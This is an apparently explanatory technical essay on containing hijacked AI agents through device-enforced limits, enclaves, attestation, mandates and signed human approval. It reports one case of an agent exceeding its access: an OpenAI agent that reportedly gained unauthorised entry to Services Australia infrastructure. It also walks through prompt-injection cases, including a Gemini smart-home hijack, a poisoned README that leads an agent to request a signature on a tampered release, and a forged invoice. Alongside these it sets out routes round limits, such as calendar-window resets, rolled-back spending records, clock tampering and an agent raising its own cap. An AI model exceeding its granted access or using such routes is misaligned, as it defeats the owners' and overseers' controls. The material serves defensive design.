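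SecurityWeek reports that the security firm SafeBreach, where one of the three researchers works, has since hijacked Gemini's voice assistant by another route, ordinary message notifications. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google fixed the problem that November by improving its classifiers. Google describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Even so, leaving a command out of the interface prevents its misuse even when a classifier fails to recognise a new form of attack, because the assistant can't call a command it doesn't have.

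### Permissions for household devices

Home systems already let an owner withhold some commands. Matter, a standard that lets household devices from different manufacturers work together, has four main privilege levels for a device's controllers. View lets a controller read the device's state, and Operate lets it use the device's normal functions. Manage covers lasting settings, and Administer includes control over who else has access. A controller with the Operate level can unlock a Matter door lock but can't add a new entry code, so an attacker who hijacked an agent with that level could unlock the door but couldn't create a code to get back in later.

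Matter stores these permissions in an access control list, which has the weakness that Miller and colleagues describe. The list names controllers, such as a hub. If a lighting schedule, a phone app and an AI agent all send commands through that hub, the lock can't distinguish their commands. To give the agent less power than the hub, an owner has to give the agent its own controller identity or have the hub check the agent's requests.

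Home Assistant, a popular open-source home automation program, lets the owner choose which devices to expose to a voice or AI assistant. If the owner leaves the window motors off the list, the assistant gets no command for them. An attack like the one on Gemini could then reach the lights but not the windows. Nassi and colleagues also advise users to give assistants as few permissions as possible. They leave this measure out of their risk estimate because they want defences that keep the functions available and don't require users to have security expertise.

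A list of devices is still a coarse control. Once the owner exposes the thermostat, the assistant can choose any temperature the thermostat accepts. Home Assistant also lets the owner write a small script and expose that instead. The script can check each request and pass on only those within the owner's limits.

### Setting 16 to 24 degrees

Suppose an owner wants an agent to manage the heating of a house while the family is away. The thermostat accepts settings from 7 to 30 degrees Celsius, and the owner exposes a single command:

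set_temperature(*t*), valid only if 16 ≤ *t* ≤ 24

Suppose an email persuades the agent to waste as much energy as possible. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 4 degrees outside and the owner wants 19 inside, the difference is 15 degrees. At 24 degrees, the highest setting the narrow command allows, the difference is 20, so the heating uses about a third more energy. With the thermostat's full range, the attacker could choose 30 degrees and raise consumption by about 73%, and with general access to the home, the attacker could also open the windows.

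The agent is just as easy to fool in each case. The range limits the loss even if nobody detects the attack, and the owner can work out the worst result in advance. The defences that Nassi and colleagues scored make an attack less likely but don't change its impact, so an owner has good reason to use them along with the range.

The check has to run somewhere the agent can't change. An instruction in the tool description to stay between 16 and 24 isn't enough, because injected instructions can override it. A Matter thermostat with adjustable limits can enforce the range itself. A controller needs Operate access to change the temperature, but Manage access to change the minimum and maximum. The owner can therefore set the limits to 16 and 24 and give the agent's controller only Operate access. The agent must also have no other route to the thermostat, such as a saved login for the manufacturer's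 website.

Some actions are risky at any setting. Opening a ground-floor window even halfway puts an empty house at risk. The owner can withhold that command, allow it only when somebody is home, or require approval each time. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a button that reverses what the assistant did. This works for a light, but closing the window after a burglary doesn't undo the harm.

A temperature range also does not limit how often the setting changes. A hijacked agent could switch between 16 and 24 degrees every few minutes all night, and each request would be valid. The thermostat therefore needs a limit on the frequency of changes too, much as a payment device needs a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase.

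## Limits the device enforces itself

A spending cap works only if the agent can't skip the check or reset the count. Suppose the agent that publishes releases also pays for the servers that test and host them, using a payment key in a hardware device. The operator wants to limit each payment to $50 and can put that rule in three places.

A limit on the agent's use of a device can be placed in three places. The simplest is the agent's prompt, but injected text can override it there. A program on the agent's laptop is harder to bypass because injected text can't override it, but an agent that can run commands may edit the program or send its request straight to the device. The third place is the device itself. A policy enforced inside the boundary is a rule that the hardware guarding the key checks before every use, and that the caller can't change.

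*Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), an essay by Ledger, which sells such hardware, argues that a model should be free to plan and propose actions, while a fixed procedure outside it determines which ones are carried out.

### The reference monitor

Engineers have had a test for such checks since Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the reference monitor. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that a malicious user already had a legitimate account and could run programs on it, which is close to the position of a hijacked agent with a valid session. A reference monitor compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

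1. The system always invokes it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf. The operating system itself could be treated as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Hired attackers had broken into it several times. Anderson adds that a failed break-in would have proved little, since testers cannot show that no flaws remain.

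The $50 rule in a prompt fails the first two requirements. The laptop program may be short enough to verify, but an agent with administrator powers can alter it. A device can meet all three requirements if it refuses requests like "sign these 32 bytes" for the payment key, since these would let the agent avoid the check.

### Limits that need a memory

The device can enforce a cap on each payment and a list of allowed recipients by checking only the current request. It must read the amount and the recipient from the data it is about to sign, because the agent could describe a different payment from the one it submits. Some blockchain payments call a smart contract, a program whose effect is hard to see in the data. According to human.tech's *Would You Trust an AI Agent With Your Private Key?* (2026), the company's wallet simulates each transaction in an enclave before signing. human.tech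 gives the example of an agent with a $2,000 cap, three permitted contracts and an expiry time.

Totals need a record of past payments, and time limits need a clock. Suppose the operator allows $50 a payment, $200 a day and $500 a week, and the agent's access ends after 72 hours. For a payment of *a* dollars at time *t*, the device checks that

*a* ≤ 50

*a* + (payments in the 24 hours before *t*) ≤ 200

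*a* + (payments in the 7 days before *t*) ≤ 500

*t* < *start* + 72 hours

Ripple documents a spending limit for its wallets that applies over a rolling window. Each payment stops counting toward the limit once it is older than the window, which frees up room for new payments. Ripple also offers a limit that never resets. Its example allows 10 units of the cryptocurrency ether per transaction, 50 in any 24 hours and 500 in total.

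A signature quota works the same way, with each signature counting as one toward the limit. A release key limited to two signatures in any seven days would stop an agent from collecting thousands in an hour.

The device should record a payment before it releases the signature. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the power in between and keep a valid signature for a payment the device never counted. The device should also handle requests one at a time. If $150 has been spent today and two requests for $50 arrive together, the device may approve both because each fits within the daily limit on its own, bringing the total to $250 and exceeding the limit.

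### How much a hijacked agent can take

Suppose an attacker controls the agent for the full 72 hours and pays out as much as possible. The daily limit alone would allow $200 a day, or $600 in total. But all of these payments fall within one seven-day window, so the weekly limit stops them at $500. The agent's legitimate payments count toward the weekly limit too. If it spent $120 on hosting two days before the attack, the attacker can take at most $380.

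Many systems use calendar windows instead, because it is easier to store one total and clear it at midnight. Suppose the weekly total also clears at the end of Sunday, and the attacker has access from noon on Saturday to noon on Tuesday. Those 72 hours touch four calendar days:

| Day | Paid that day | Weekly count at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, from noon | $200 | $200 |
| Sunday | $200 | $400 |
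| Monday | $200 | $200, after the reset |
| Tuesday, until noon | $200 | $400 |

The attacker takes $800 in 16 payments, all within the rules. A three-day attack yields $700 if it runs from Friday noon to Monday noon, but $500 if it runs from Tuesday noon to Friday noon. The attacker can also spend $400 within a few minutes around any midnight, twice what the operator probably meant by a daily limit.

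Without a limit on total spending, the cap on each payment would do little to reduce losses. An agent making one $50 payment a second could spend almost $13 million in 72 hours, so only the wallet's balance would limit the loss. The $500 bound also applies to only one set of counters, so ten agents with separate limits could lose $5,000 between them.

### If the count or the clock can go backwards

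The calculation assumes the device has an accurate record of what it has spent. Suppose it keeps this record in a file on the laptop, encrypted so that nobody else can read or alter it. An attacker copies the file before the first payment, spends $200, and puts the old copy back. The device decrypts a genuine record that shows no spending today, and allows another $200. The attacker can repeat this until the wallet is empty. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, because they prove that the device wrote the record but not that it is the latest one.

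The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in the chip's own memory that can only go up. Ledger's *Merkle Tree & HSM* (2026) explains how Ledger Enterprise, the company's service for banks and other institutions, used such counters to protect its rules. The rules were stored in an ordinary database, and each had a version number that had to match a counter in a hardware security module. Suppose the record of who may approve payments is at version 42. When an administrator removes an employee from it, the module raises the counter to 43. If that employee then restores the old record, its version number doesn't match the counter and the module rejects it.

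Every rule needed its own counter, and the module has only a few megabytes of secure memory. Ledger therefore moved to a Merkle tree, which summarises many records in one hash. Software hashes each record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one 32-byte root remains. The module stores only this root. When a record is needed, the database sends it to the module with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, roughly 30 for a billion records. The module recomputes the root and compares it with the stored one, which won't match if the record is an old version.

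The device's clock also needs protection. If the device gets the time from the laptop, an attacker can set the clock back to keep expired access alive. Setting it forward lets the attacker spend each day's $200 without waiting, so the full $500 can be gone in minutes. The loss stops there because the access still expires when the clock reaches 72 hours. If the access had no expiry, each one-week jump would release another $500.

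### Policies in a TPM

The TPM 2.0 specification lets an operator attach an authorisation policy to a key when creating it. The key carries a hash that stands for a list of conditions. To use the key, a program opens a session and sends one command per condition. After each success, the TPM updates a hash for the session:

*new* = *H*(*old* ‖ *condition*)

The TPM signs only if the final value equals the one stored with the key, so a program can't leave out a condition. The operator must also switch off the key's ordinary password access, or a caller with the password can ignore the policy.

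One kind of condition requires a signature from another key, and that signature can cover the exact command the TPM will run. In the release example, the developer could use a key on a phone to approve the hash of the release file, and the TPM would not sign any other hash. Unlike the hash check in Sambrook and Sovio's gateway, this check would still work if the agent had administrator powers on the laptop, provided the agent couldn't get approval from the phone.

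A TPM can compare its clock with a fixed time and keep a counter that stops a key after a set number of authorisations. It can't enforce the $50 cap, because it has no command that reads an amount from a payment. Its clock also runs only while the chip has power, so 72 hours of access may last a week on a laptop that is off at night.

Nobody can change the policy of an existing key, but an operator can write a policy that accepts any later policy signed by a named key, which can be in a different device. Whoever holds that signing key controls the rules. A signed policy doesn't expire by itself, so an attacker could present an old, looser one unless the policies also check a counter.

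### Rules in processor enclaves

Turnkey and Coinbase keep customers' signing keys in processor enclaves on rented servers, and apply rules that can read a payment's amount and recipient. In a white paper, Turnkey (2025) explains how its enclaves process a request:

1. The agent signs the request with its own key and adds the time.
2. The policy engine, which runs in an enclave, receives the request and a copy of the customer's users and rules.
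3. It checks the signature and the rules, and returns a signed decision to allow or deny.
4. The enclave with the payment key accepts that decision as proof of permission and signs the payment.

Turnkey contrasts this with services that check rules on ordinary servers, where an intruder can bypass them. It also claims that any change to the rules would alter the enclave's attestation. But according to the white paper, a customer's rules come from a database that Turnkey treats as untrusted. Attestation would therefore cover the program that applies the rules but not the rules themselves, which depend on signatures from a separate enclave.

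Those signatures are timestamped and expire, to prevent a database administrator from restoring old rules or revoked users, but a copy that hasn't expired would still pass. The policy engine also stores no data of its own between requests, and the customer data listed in the white paper includes no running total, so the design as described could enforce the $50 cap but not the $200 or $500 limits.

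How the rules combine matters too. Turnkey's *Policy overview* says that a matching "deny" rule always beats an "allow" rule, and that one matching "allow" rule is otherwise enough. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets* guide offers four rules for a trading agent:

- Allow the agent to sign transactions from its wallet.
- Allow it to send to one exchange.
- Deny any transaction above 0.5 ether.
- Allow transactions above 0.1 ether if a person also approves.

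If an operator installed all four rules as written, the agent could send up to 0.5 ether to any address without anyone's approval, because the first rule permits it. To restrict the agent, the operator would have to rewrite the second and fourth rules as "deny" rules. The cap also applies only to ether. A transfer of a dollar-linked token has an ether value of zero, so the operator needs another rule for tokens.

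Coinbase's *Policy Engine* page describes a simpler order, in which the first matching rule decides and Coinbase rejects any request that matches none. A rule can limit the value and the recipients, and an older Coinbase page also describes limits in dollars. For one group of wallets, rules can't set these limits on the operation that signs a bare hash, so an operator who allows that operation gives the agent a way around them.

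Coinbase's documentation is less clear about where the policy check happens. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* places it in the enclave. The *Security* page lists signature checks, key generation and signing as the enclave's tasks, but not policy checks. It also says the enclave has no persistent storage, so any running total would have to come from outside the enclave with each request.

### Rules in Ledger's security modules

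Ledger Enterprise enforces its rules in hardware security modules. According to Ledger's *Workspace administration* guide, a rule can specify who may create a payment, a range of amounts, a list of recipients and up to three rounds of approval. An account can have up to four rules, and the first one that matches a payment applies.

In Ledger's example, the first rule covers payments of up to 20 bitcoin to any address. The second covers payments of 20 to 50 bitcoin, but only to listed addresses. Ledger rejects a payment of 60 because no rule covers it. It also rejects a payment of 30 to an unlisted address, but two payments of 15 to that address would both fit the first rule because the limits apply to each transaction separately. Five people must approve each payment under either rule, and the example relies on them to notice when a payment has been split.

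Device-enforced limits for agents are partly a plan. In July 2026, Ledger was still inviting companies to ask for early access to its policies for agents.

### Who can change the rules

| System | Who can change the rules | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Nobody, or the holder of a key named in the original policy | A signature, which can come from another device |
| Coinbase | Anyone with suitable access to the customer's project | Coinbase's web portal, or an API key with permission to modify policies |
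| Turnkey | The root quorum, or users whom existing rules permit | Requests signed with a user's API key, passkey or security key |
| Ledger | At least two administrators | Confirmation on each administrator's own hardware device |

At Coinbase, the permission to modify policies is a setting on an API key. If the operator's setup program and the agent use the same key, the agent can raise its own limit, and the hardware will enforce the new limit.

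Turnkey's *Root quorum* page describes a group of users whose decisions bypass the policy engine entirely. A new organisation has a root quorum of one person. Turnkey needs this bypass because an organisation could otherwise write rules so strict that nobody could correct them. Its guide warns customers never to make an agent a root user. But one of its setup methods briefly puts the agent's user in the root quorum, and if the next step fails, the agent may stay there. Turnkey also publishes instructions for an AI assistant to do the whole setup. The manual version starts from root credentials, so the assistant presumably needs similar authority. Injected text could then make it write looser rules.

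Ledger's arrangement keeps the channel for changing limits furthest from the agent. Ledger's *Edit the admin rule* page says that Ledger itself can't alter a customer's rules. To change the number of required approvals, an administrator checks the new number on a hardware device, and the change takes effect only after as many administrators as the current rule requires have approved it. All pending requests then fail, so nobody can collect approvals under one rule and use them under another.

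Circle, which issues a digital dollar, emails the operator a code to confirm each rule on its agent wallets. Email is a separate channel only if the agent can't read the operator's mail, and many operators give their agents that access.

### Paying the wrong supplier

The main objection to these limits is that a payment can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. Suppose the approved recipients are a hosting company and a firm that rents out test phones, and the agent accepts a forged invoice telling it to pay the phone firm $50 for hosting. The amount is within the cap and the recipient is on the list, so the device signs, because it cannot check which bill the operator owed.

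Limits, like the thermostat's range, cap the loss whether or not the device detects the error. The operator can decide beforehand whether to risk losing $500 so that an agent can pay bills unattended. If that is too much, the operator can lower the limits, but more legitimate payments will then stop and wait for a person.

This answer is convincing for payments, because the harm grows with the amount spent and a cap on the total limits it. It works much less well for signatures, because a quota of one release a week still lets a hijacked agent sign one tampered file that every customer's computer may install. Where a single action can do unlimited damage, the operator needs a commitment to the exact file or a person's approval.

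### Why changing a rule needs more approval than using it

An attacker who can change the cap from $50 to $50,000 doesn't need to bypass it. Permission to change a rule therefore includes permission to do anything a new version of the rule could allow. Suppose payments above $50 need two people's approval, but one person can edit the rules. An attacker who deceives that person can remove the requirement and then make the payment, so in practice large payments need only one person's approval. For this reason, Ripple advises customers to make the rules for changing policies stricter than those for routine work.

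Ledger's minimum can fall short of this. In its bitcoin example, five people must approve a payment, but a workspace may let as few as two administrators change the approval process. The administrators have their own devices and a different role, which makes them harder to deceive through a routine request. Still, a company that wants five approvals for a payment should require more than two to change that rule.

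Requiring more approvers also makes it easier to lose control by accident. Turnkey gives the example of a root quorum that needs approval from any two of five people. An attacker who compromises two of them can take everything, and if four lose their credentials, nobody can change the rules again. Ripple suggests a separate emergency rule with a narrow purpose and independent approvers.

Tightening a rule doesn't need the stronger approval that loosening one does. If one person can stop the agent immediately, an attacker who deceives that person can interrupt the agent's work but can't spend any money. Turnkey lets a customer cut off an agent by deleting its user account. Restoring access should require the stronger approval, because an attacker would want access restored.

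## Identifying the calling software and recording its actions

A spending cap or a signature quota applies to a particular caller, so the device has to recognise that caller. The user account isn't enough, because many programs on the developer's laptop share it. When a request to sign the release file arrives, the operator may want to know four things:

- Which program is calling?
- What code is it running: the agent the operator installed, or an altered copy?
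- Who instructed it: the developer, or a stranger whose text it read?
- Who approved this action?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. An unaltered agent can follow a stranger's instructions, and a developer can approve a request that came from malware.

Many services can't reliably tell which program is calling them. Amazon requires shopping agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in each web request. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon recently blocked Meta's agent, Muse, which doesn't send this text. But any program can leave the text out or copy another program's. An agent that runs under a person's account is even harder to identify, because its actions look like that person's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, recommends giving each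 agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it.

A key that only one program can use is much better evidence than a name. The operator has to make sure that no other program, and no altered version of the same one, can use the key.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets one computer check what software another is running before trusting it with a secret. Suppose the company moves its release agent to an enclave on a rented server. A key service will send the agent its login key only if the enclave is running the approved build.

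1. Measure. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, which gives the measurement *M* = *H*(*code*).
2. Sign. The key service sends a random number *r*. The enclave generates a temporary key pair with public key *pk*, and the hardware signs all three values with its attestation key *ak*: *a* = Sign(*ak*, *M* ‖ *r* ‖ *pk*).
3. Verify. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that *r* is the number it just sent, and that *M* matches the approved build.
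4. Release the key. The service encrypts the login key under *pk* and sends it. Only the enclave that generated the key pair can decrypt it.

Including *r* prevents an attacker from replaying an attestation from an earlier session, and including *pk* prevents an attacker between the two computers from forwarding a genuine attestation and collecting the login key.

Attestation shows only what code is running. If the service then gives that code a key of its own, later signatures with the key help show which program is calling. Neither step shows who instructed the agent or who approved an action. A matching measurement also doesn't mean the code is safe, since a buggy build has the same measurement every time.

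A laptop usually can't attest an agent's code this way. Its TPM can attest that a key is in hardware, but Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, combines evidence about the calling program, the protection of its keys and the person who authorised it. No full implementation exists, and the security argument is informal, with no proof or measurements. The description below therefore covers how the design is meant to work.

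The authenticator is a background program that runs with separate privileges from the agent and keeps its keys in secure hardware. A second trusted program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections. The runtime also supplies the address of each service, as a browser does for a passkey. The design uses four kinds of key:

| Key | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
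| Approver's key | The person's passkey device | Long-lived |
| Authenticator's identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | The life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent's login key, one for each agent and service | The same hardware | Until the permission expires or someone revokes it; one task in the cloud |
| Evidence key, which signs records | The same hardware | Replaced at intervals |

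A service may not understand every manufacturer's attestation format, so the authenticator translates the evidence into one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| 3 | An enclave that also isolates and measures the agent's software |
| 2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, with the agent's software outside it |
| 1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud provider's identity service alone |
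| 0 | Ordinary software |

A service could then require level 2 and a person's approval for publishing, whatever brand of computer the agent uses. But a single scale leaves out some differences. The memory attacks of 2025 recovered keys from server enclaves, so for a company worried about physical access, level 3 in someone else's data centre may be weaker than level 2 on its own premises.

The operator grants permission through a mandate, a statement signed by a person that limits what an agent may do. It identifies the agent's key and authenticator, and sets the minimum assurance level, the permitted services and actions, and an expiry time. It also specifies which actions need fresh approval and whether the agent may delegate. For the release, the developer might let the agent read the version history freely until Friday but require approval for every signature.

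The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate's hash replaces the random challenge a website would normally send, so the signature covers the whole mandate and existing passkeys need no changes.

### A release from request to verification

The Agent Authenticator proves an agent's identity to a service, called the relying party. For the release file, the relying party could be the company's own signing service, with the signing key in a hardware security module behind it.

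The agent must register once. The service sends a random number, and the authenticator generates a login key for this service and returns an attestation that includes the number. The developer reads a plain-language version of the mandate and signs it. The service checks the attestation and the signed mandate, then stores the agent's public key under the developer's account as a credential the service can revoke separately.

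Later, the agent requests a signature on release 2.1:

1. The runtime connects to the signing service, which sends a new challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits this service and action, that it hasn't expired, and that the assurance level is still high enough.
3. The authenticator assembles a statement *d* with the service's address, the challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the requested action, here "sign release 2.1 with hash *c*". One flag in *d* marks an action within the mandate, and another marks one that a person has approved.
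4. Because signatures need approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. If the developer agrees, the passkey signs the hash of *d*, so nobody can reuse the approval for another request.
5. The authenticator signs *d* with the agent's login key and sends both signatures to the service.
6. The service checks that it hasn't revoked the credential, that the address is its own and that the challenge is unused. It then checks the agent's signature, the counter, the mandate, the assurance level and the developer's approval.

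If all the checks pass, the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. The agent uses the token to submit the file. As with DPoP, having the key doesn't prove that the file is the right one, so the service must store *c* with the token and compare it with the hash of the submitted file. If they match, the service signs the file with the release key, and customers' update programs verify that signature as usual.

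The counter has to rise with every login. If it doesn't, the service treats the key as copied and revokes the credential. If a busy agent sends logins 8 and 9 at almost the same time and 9 arrives first, the service may mistake login 8 for one made with a copied key.

Suppose the poisoned README makes the agent request a signature on the tampered file. The right agent is calling the right service at the right assurance level, and the mandate permits release signatures, so only the developer's refusal can stop the signing. If the mandate allowed signatures without approval, the service would sign the file. The developer could prevent this by putting the approved hash in the mandate, turning it into a commitment.

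After assessing five real incidents, Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three and contained two. The Nx malware, for example, would have found no agent credentials on disk. That prediction holds only if every service the agent uses accepts the new logins, since otherwise the developer has to keep some old tokens. To ease adoption, Ganesan fits the design to systems that services already use, including OAuth, Git and SSH.

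### Delegating part of a mandate

The release agent may want a second agent to run tests. If its mandate permits delegation, it can give the second agent a child mandate that meets four conditions:

*services*(child) ⊆ *services*(parent)

*actions*(child) ⊆ *actions*(parent)

*expiry*(child) ≤ *expiry*(parent)

*minimum level*(child) ≥ *minimum level*(parent)

The second agent also needs its own attested key. If the parent mandate covers two repositories until Friday, the child mandate could cover one of them for an hour, but not a third repository or the following week. When work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the new agent likewise gets a new key and a child mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

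These conditions limit each child mandate but not the total across several, so a spending limit still needs one counter that covers them all.

### A record that reveals deletions

The authenticator writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request. Each record names the agent, the person behind the mandate, the action, its target and the outcome. The evidence key signs the record, and a hash links it to all earlier ones:

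*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *record*ₙ)

If someone deletes record 41 from a list of 60, every hash from that point on changes. An attacker who controls the list could recompute them, so copies of the latest hash have to exist elsewhere. The authenticator includes that hash in every login, so each service gets a copy. It also periodically registers the hash with a transparency service, an outside log that returns a receipt for each entry.

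The record covers only what passes through the authenticator. In the release example, it would show a request to sign the tampered file but not the README line that caused the request. The runtime can report local actions such as file edits, but Ganesan labels those entries separately because they come from the software that runs the agent.

An agent that breaks into a service without logging in leaves no entry. McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The agency learned of it from OpenAI in September. McMullen, who runs an identity company, concludes that governments need records they hold themselves. In a case like this, those records would have to include the service's own logs.

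### Two weaknesses on an ordinary computer

On a laptop, the authenticator should sign only for processes it launched. It identifies them by their lineage (which process started which) and by a code signature where the operating system supports one. This would prevent malware that the developer started from another window from getting signatures.

Lineage is weak evidence, however. If the agent installs a poisoned package, the package's code also descends from the agent, so a check that accepts all the agent's descendants accepts the malware too. Linux also assigns a new parent to a process whose parent exits, so the authenticator may lose track of where the process came from. Ganesan acknowledges that the check is weaker where the system can't establish lineage reliably, and relies on a person's approval for high-risk actions. Another suggestion, which still needs study, is to run each agent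 in a small virtual machine with its own attestation. This would separate the agent from other programs on the laptop, but not from a malicious package inside the virtual machine.

An administrator can defeat the lineage check entirely and can also stop the recorder. Ganesan responds that stopping the recorder leaves a provable gap, because the authenticator regularly sends a signed signal that it is running. The records are therefore tamper-evident (changes show) but not tamper-proof. Someone still has to notice the gap and decide what it means, since a laptop that goes to sleep would presumably leave one too.

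An attacker with administrator powers might do better to leave the recorder running and add false records than to stop it. Secure hardware prevents the attacker from copying the evidence key, but may still sign with it on request, as it does with other keys, so the false records could have valid signatures. Replacing the key at intervals protects records from earlier periods, and a service's own logs may contradict the false ones. Ganesan's threat model excludes such an attacker on a developer's computer.

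### Running the agent itself in an enclave

A different approach protects the agent, as well as its keys, from the administrator. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to Arm processors that creates virtual machines whose memory the main operating system can't read or change. AgenTEE runs the agent, the language model and each outside application in separate virtual machines of this kind.

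Each virtual machine starts from a public software image and sends its owner a signed attestation. The owner checks the attestation, then sends the private data, such as the model's weights or the agent's instructions. The virtual machines also attest to one another before they exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't read.

AgenTEE's protection increased total response time by less than 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. The researchers tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, and took the median of nine queries. The chatbot with the smaller model, for example, took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45. For the planner with the larger model, the paper reports an increase of 4.08%, but the times it lists, 485.18 and 462.31 seconds, give 4.9%, which is still below the stated maximum.

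No commercial hardware with this Arm extension existed, so the tests ran on a prototype that imitates it on an inexpensive board. The percentages may be different on commercial hardware. If a faster chip shortens the model's work more than it shortens the time isolation adds, the overhead will be a larger share of the total. The tests measured only exchanges between an agent and its model, not work such as building and uploading a release.

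An agent in such an environment could reach level 3 on Ganesan's scale, which would give the signing service evidence about the agent's software as well as its key. An administrator on the same machine couldn't alter the running agent or read a login token from its memory, as they could on an ordinary laptop.

The agent would still be open to prompt injection. The hardware measures the software image when the virtual machine starts, and the agent reads the README later, as data. The agent's code and measurement stay the same whether it then requests a signature on the right file or the tampered one. Abdollahi and colleagues recognise that a language model can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, but they designed AgenTEE to protect the assets of the companies that supply the model, agent and applications from theft by one another or by the device's operating system.

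The design also assumes that users trust the operating system on their own device, because it passes their requests to the agent. Malware that controls the operating system could therefore send the agent a false request. The attestation would still be correct, since the agent's code would be unchanged.

### NIST's work on agent identity

No settled standard yet connects these pieces of evidence. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence took up the problem in February 2026 with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should depend on specific hardware, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to trace its actions back to a person's authorisation. They focused on agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources.

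In its August post, NIST answers some of these questions in general terms. It recommends separate identities and warns that an agent running commands with a user's authority undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something. It also reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkeys, is in the early stages of studying authenticators for agents linked to their users' identities. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Identity tokens are only as reliable as the protection of the key that signs them. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

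On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed with principles for such systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* lists among them an identity traceable to whoever launched the agent, temporary and revocable access, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. These closely resemble Ganesan's goals, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.)

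### Who gave the instruction

Ledger, which sells devices for approving transactions, argues that identity systems can make a misleading record look official. It writes, "An agent can be owned by me but controlled by you." A payment might then be logged as made by the owner's agent when somebody else caused it. Ledger compares this with early online card payments, where the card number identified an account but not the person using it. It recommends a check at the moment of each important action.

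Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a similar case from another vendor. A traveller gives her household's assistant the login for her airline account, and one night it spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. If the assistant had a separate key, the airline could tell which agent acted but not who gave the order. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, proposes linking the agent to a credential from the person's government or bank. The airline could then see whom the agent represents, but a hijacked agent would present the same credential.

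Both companies have products to sell, but the release example supports their main point. After reading the poisoned README, the developer's agent has a valid key, correct attested code and a genuine mandate, and none of these reveals the stranger's part in the request. However, Ledger overstates the problem when it calls such a record worse than none, because the company could still use it to identify which credential to revoke and which other releases to inspect.

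Ledger also proposes a secure channel through which the agent can confirm that an instruction comes from its owner. This would expose a forged command, but not the stranger's text in the README, which the agent reads while carrying out the developer's genuine request to prepare a release. Approval at the moment of signing doesn't identify the stranger either, but it can prevent the harm. If the developer has checked and approved the exact file, the signature is safe whatever text prompted the request.

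## Proving that a person approved

In Ganesan's design, the developer's approval reaches the signing service as a signature from the developer's passkey. The service has to judge from that signature what the developer did, and there are four claims it might support:

- Presence: someone touched the device.
- Identity: the right person touched it.
- Consent: that person agreed to something.
- Approval: that person agreed to this particular action.

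A cleaner who brushes against a security key shows only that someone was present. A developer who enters a PIN to log in to a website shows identity and consent to the login, but hasn't approved a release. To stop a hijacked agent from getting a tampered file signed, the service needs evidence that a person approved the release.

### What a passkey can report

In the passkey standard, the authenticator signs a message that includes yes-or-no flags for the user's presence and identity. According to W3C, the presence flag records a simple test, usually a touch. The verification flag records that the authenticator also checked something like a PIN or a fingerprint. By default, a website asks for verification but accepts a login without it. Corbado's *WebAuthn user verification and user presence* explains that a site can instead require verification, in which case a login without the flag fails.

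Verification shows a site only that the same user passed the check each time, not who that user is. If two people have enrolled fingerprints on one phone or know the same PIN, they count as one user under the standard.

The W3C standard has no flag for consent. It defines consent as the user agreeing with what they are asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt, and no sensor can measure that. The standard takes a touch or a fingerprint as a sign of consent.

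An ordinary login says nothing about approval of an action either. For that, a service can put the hash of an action in place of the login challenge, as in Ganesan's design. In simplified form, the signature is then

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *site* ‖ *flags* ‖ *H*(*action*))

and a relying party can check that it belongs to this action and no other. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorising transactions by people, organisations and agents, depends on such a hash, or digest. Its approver "approves a digest, not a screen". The approval leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged, and it has no effect if the approver lacked the authority to give it.

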